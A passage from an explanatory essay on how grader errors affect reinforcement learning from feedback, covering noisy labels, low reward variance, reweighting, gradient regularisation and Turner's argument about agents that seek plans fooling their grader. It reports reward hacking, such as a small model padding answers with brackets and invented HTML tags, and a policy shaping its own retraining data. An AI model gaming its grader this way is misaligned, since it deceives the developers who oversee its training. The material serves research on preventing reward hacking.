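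Random flips do little harm because they don't favour any kind of answer. If a verdict flips with probability $\varepsilon$, a right answer has an expected reward of $1 - \varepsilon$ and a wrong one $\varepsilon$. Right answers still earn $1 - 2\varepsilon$ more on average, and over many answers the flips largely cancel. In Hou's experiment the flips were fixed for each exact text, so some wrong answers would always have counted as right. But nothing about these answers distinguished them from other wrong answers, so the policy couldn't learn to write more of them.

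GRPO's normalisation doesn't exactly remove the factor $1 - 2\varepsilon$, although Hou claims it does. It would if each reward took its expected value, but actual rewards are still 0 or 1, and their standard deviation doesn't shrink by the same factor. In a large group of answers of which half are right, the normalised rewards of right and wrong answers differ by 2 on average without flips and by 1.6 with 10% flips. The Adam optimiser can compensate for smaller gradients by taking relatively larger steps, but the updates are still noisier. With 30% flips, the two seeds retained 61% and 83% of the validation gain at step 60.

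Grader errors harm selection more because it has no later steps in which they can cancel. If only one of 32 answers is right, a grader that flips 10% of its labels marks about three wrong answers as right. Choosing at random among the answers marked right then finds the correct one 27% of the time.

The comparison between random and systematic errors isn't quite fair, because the error rates were so different. About 76% of the untrained model's answers had the right format but a wrong result, so the format reward was wrong far more often than one time in ten. Yu's study compares the types of error at similar rates, with about 25% of labels wrong in each case. On LunarLander, where a craft has to land on a pad, the method without a critic had a return of 262 with clean labels and 70 when labels were flipped independently of the true difference between the runs. The return fell only to 258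 when the flips were concentrated on runs that were nearly equally good, and to 250 when the judge tended to favor whichever run came first.

Random errors can be very harmful if there are enough of them. Independent flips at a rate of 25% halve the average signal without reducing the noise, because they reverse clear comparisons as well as close ones. The method that used a critic as a correction lost nothing measurable under any of these errors. A preference for the first run is systematic, but it did little damage because the policy couldn't control the order in which the judge saw the runs. The policy can exploit a preference for a certain format, though, because it decides how to format its answers.

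### Accurate scores that are too flat

An accurate grader can also be poor at training a policy because its scores are too close together. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reward variance, the variance of the grader's scores over the answers the policy currently generates for a prompt. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reward variance depends on how far apart they are and how likely the policy is to generate each answer.

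Suppose a policy writes an adequate answer about half the time, a good one about half the time, and a superb one once in a million attempts.

| Answer | True score | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Superb | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Grader A orders all three answers correctly, and Grader B gets one of the three pairs wrong. Both use the full range from 0 to 1. But the policy almost never writes the superb answer, so early training depends on the gap between adequate and good, which is 100 times as large under Grader B. For a simple policy with a separate parameter for each answer, training with Grader A takes about 100 times as long to make the good answer dominant. Given enough time, the policy would come to favour the superb answer under Grader A and the good one under Grader B.

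Razin and colleagues prove a general version. For policies that generate text token by token, the time needed to raise the expected true score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. Cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long. In their proof, low variance shrinks both the gradient and the higher derivatives, so the gradient can't grow quickly. Since $V$ depends on the policy, a grader that separates one model's answers well can give another's nearly equal rewards.

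The researchers tested this with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using ArmoRM's scores as the true ones. They trained five graders on different mixtures of pairs written by the policy itself and pairs from a public dataset, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. With all the graders on a common scale, the sixth had a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the others. Although its accuracy was perfect, training against it raised the true score much more slowly than less accurate graders did. In the first couple of epochs (passes over the training prompts), one of the learned graders did better than ArmoRM itself.

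After one epoch, the gain in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of graders, including one built to be accurate but have low reward variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy is partly due to the experiment's design. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that accuracy matters more the longer training lasts. With the learned graders, the true score levelled off sooner and could then fall. In a further test with four public reward models, the one with the highest reward variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the gain in true score was not correspondingly large.

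Flattening a grader too much can weaken the signal that the policy needs. A penalty on score differences between paraphrases may also shrink the difference between the scores of a correct proof and a flawed one. The developer can rescale the scores to restore that difference, but rescaling also enlarges the remaining errors.

### Reweighting the old comparisons

One remedy is to retrain the grader so that it fits best on the answers the policy writes now. New comparisons would do this directly but cost money. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reuse the old comparisons with new weights. If $\pi_1$ is the starting model and $\pi$ the current policy, the loss for a pair $(y_w, y_l)$ gets the weight

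$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

With this weight, the average loss on the old pairs equals, in expectation, the average loss on pairs from the current policy. The correction matters most when the grader can't represent the true scores, because with unlimited data the weights would affect the result only in that case.

However, the weights can be extremely uneven. If the share of answers with invented references has grown from 1% to 90%, a pair with two such answers gets a weight of 8,100, a mixed pair 9.1 and a pair with none 0.01. Among 80,000 old pairs, about eight would have two such answers, and those eight would dominate the loss. The usual formula gives an effective sample size of 12. The paper's error bound is also proportional to the largest weight.

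The researchers therefore raised the weights to the power $\eta = 0.001$ in their language experiments, and also limited large weights. The power alone turns a weight of 8,100 into 1.009. Even a pair whose log weight is 100 would count only about 10% more than one whose log weight is zero. The theorem applies to the full weights, so it provides little evidence about a grader trained with weights this close to equal.

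Besides retraining the grader after every 100,000 samples, the method resets part of the optimiser and starts measuring drift from the current policy instead of the original one. In a summarisation task judged by another reward model, Pythia-1B's summaries beat the reference summaries in 62.9% of comparisons after standard training and 73.6% after three rounds of the new method, averaged over three seeds. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%.

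An ablation with one seed suggests that most of the gain came from changing the reference point of the drift penalty. Standard training had a win rate of 59.6%. Changing only the reference point raised this to 67.5%, and two rounds of the full method reached 68.6%, so the reweighted grader accounts for about one of the nine percentage points gained. Weakening the original penalty didn't match the full method. Larger values of $\eta$, up to 0.03, gave no further improvement.

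The case for full reweighting is clearer in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a very small reward network, where the researchers didn't flatten the weights. Standard training stalled, while three rounds of correction came close to the best policy. But reweighting can only change how much each existing label counts. If none of the old pairs contains an invented reference, reweighting them can't teach the grader that invented references are bad.

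### Flat regions of the policy's parameters

A different remedy leaves the grader alone and changes where the policy ends up. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, maximise

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2,$$

where $J(\phi)$ is the policy's average learned score and $\phi$ are the policy's parameters. The penalty concerns how steeply the average score changes when the policy's parameters change. It doesn't flatten the grader's scores, and it is unrelated to the smoothness of the pairwise loss that trained the grader.

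For a single parameter $\phi$, the slope near a maximum at $\phi_0$ with curvature $h$ is about $h(\phi_0 - \phi)$. At a distance of 0.1 from the maximum, the squared slope is 0.01 if $h = 1$ and 1 if $h = 10$. The penalty therefore pushes training away from sharp peaks and towards broad ones, even though the slope is zero at the top of both.

Their argument for why broad peaks are safer has three steps.

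1. The penalty favours policies whose average score survives small changes in the parameters.
2. Under certain assumptions, such a policy rarely produces two nearby answers with very different learned scores.
3. If the true score changes only gradually, nearby answers with very different learned scores must be errors of the grader.

For the last step, suppose the true scores of two answers within distance $\delta$ differ by at most $L\delta$, and let $P$ be the share of the policy's pairs that are this close but have learned scores more than $K$ apart. The grader's expected pairwise loss then exceeds that of the true scores by at least

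$$2\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P.$$

With $K = 2$, $L\delta = 0.5$ and $P = 10\%$, this is 0.013. Avoiding sharp pairs removes only this source of error. If a grader overrates every answer with invented references by the same amount, its maximum is broad, flat and wrong, and the penalty might even favour that maximum. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, although they didn't see it in their experiments.

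The proof also assumes normally distributed actions in a continuous space, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens. The assumption that the true score changes gradually is doubtful for mathematics, where one wrong sign can ruin a solution. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theory is. In chatbot training, GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, both supplied the preference labels and judged the results. In the mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B judged the answers during training, but the table reports accuracy measured against the true solutions.

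| Regularisation | Chatbot win rate, 1.5B | Chatbot win rate, 3B | GSM8K accuracy, 0.5B | GSM8K accuracy, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Drift penalty | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, the 0.5B model learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores kept rising while true accuracy collapsed, and the policy's gradient norm rose too. Developers can measure that norm without new labels, so it could serve as a warning sign.

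Ackermann and colleagues also use the idea to reinterpret resetting the drift penalty's reference point. In their summarisation runs, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the policy's optimum and the grader's loss on the policy's answers all fell during each round. Resets raised Pythia-1B's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% but made little difference for Qwen2.5-1.5B (82.5% and 82.0%). This could explain why most of the gain in the earlier reweighting experiments came from the new reference point.

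### When the policy writes the retraining pairs

Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers seems the most reliable remedy, because it lowers the coverage coefficient and adds new information. But the policy then influences what its grader learns. In alignment collapse, a term from 2026 work on repeated RLHF, the policy exploits the grader's errors, and the resulting data either leave those errors uncorrected or make them worse.

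Suppose a developer collects 10,000 new pairs from the current policy. If a share $p$ of the policy's answers contain invented references, a share $2p(1-p)$ of the pairs have exactly one answer with them. Only these pairs directly show whether annotators like the references. There are 5,000 such pairs at $p = 50\%$, but only about 20 at $p = 99.9\%$. Retraining early would therefore correct the error easily, but once nearly every answer contains invented references, the grader has almost nothing to learn from, even if every annotator can spot them.

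The few remaining comparisons between answers with and without invented references may also mislead the grader. Once nearly all answers contain invented references, those without them may be mostly failures, such as answers that break off after one sentence. Annotators then rightly prefer the longer answers. If the grader learns from these labels to reward the references themselves, the next policy will invent even more of them, even though every label was correct.

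The chain rule separates the policy's two effects. If the retrained grader's parameters $\theta(\phi)$ depend on the policy's parameters $\phi$, the average learned score changes as

$$\frac{d}{d\phi} J\big(\phi, \theta(\phi)\big) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi} + \left(\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}.$$

Ordinary training follows only the first term and treats the grader as fixed, so it ignores how the policy's answers will affect the next grader. Simply adding the second term would be dangerous, because the policy could then raise its future scores by changing the grader to give higher scores. A developer would want to penalise that influence instead. A simpler precaution is to compare the policy's new answers with answers from older models, which keeps the contrast in the data whatever the policy writes.

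### Does optimising against a grader search for its errors?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, gives a more general reason for distrust in his essay *Don't Design Agents Which Exploit Adversarial Inputs* (2022). If an agent chooses plans by how highly a grader rates them, the highest-rated plan may be one that fools the grader. The more plans the agent can consider, the more likely it is to find such a plan. Turner thinks nobody will build a grader that no plan can fool, so he rejects this way of designing agents. He compares a child who wants to work hard with one who wants a high evaluation from his mother and who therefore, unlike the first, has a reason to look for ways to deceive her.

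The harm from the search depends on the kind of errors the grader makes. Suppose the true scores of 1,000 plans and the grader's errors are independent and both follow standard normal distributions. The top-rated plan then has an expected learned score of about 4.6, half from error and half from real quality, so the search still helps. Suppose instead that one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets a top score from the grader. A search over 100 plans has about a 1% chance of including such a plan, and a search over 100,000 almost always includes one. Turner's conclusion requires errors of this second kind and a search powerful enough to find them.

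It also requires an agent that aims at the grader's approval, which training on a grader's scores doesn't necessarily produce. Turner himself argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that rewards reinforce whatever behaviour preceded them, and that a trained system need not have reward as its goal. A policy that never happens to write an answer that fools the grader gets no reward for doing so. But a policy can still learn to exploit the grader's errors without aiming at anything, because it tries many answers and training reinforces those that score well. The models that learned to produce brackets and HTML tags are an example.

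The grader can be updated while the policy trains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) kept collecting human comparisons of the current policy's behaviour throughout training. When the reward model was instead trained only on comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Fresh comparisons let people see an exploit once it becomes common and mark it down.

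This reply assumes that people recognise the exploit, that the comparisons include answers without it, and that corrections arrive before the policy has done serious harm. Turner's argument is strongest where the first assumption fails, because people who are misled by the exploit will give good labels to answers that use it in every round.

In one of Yu's tests, fresh feedback wasn't enough to train a reliable lander. A Google language model judged LunarLander runs, with the added requirement that the craft land on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge preferred the left landing in 98% of left-versus-right pairs. Yet in the first experiment, every run crashed for all five seeds, even though the judge compared the current policy's behaviour throughout. Early in training, nearly all pairs consisted of two crashes, and the written descriptions left out the speeds and leg contacts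 that distinguish a near-landing from a violent impact. After Yu added these details, nearly all runs that didn't crash ended on the left, but only 27% of runs landed, compared with 92% when the labels came from the true objective. The judge was still right on only 53% of pairs of nearly equal crashes.
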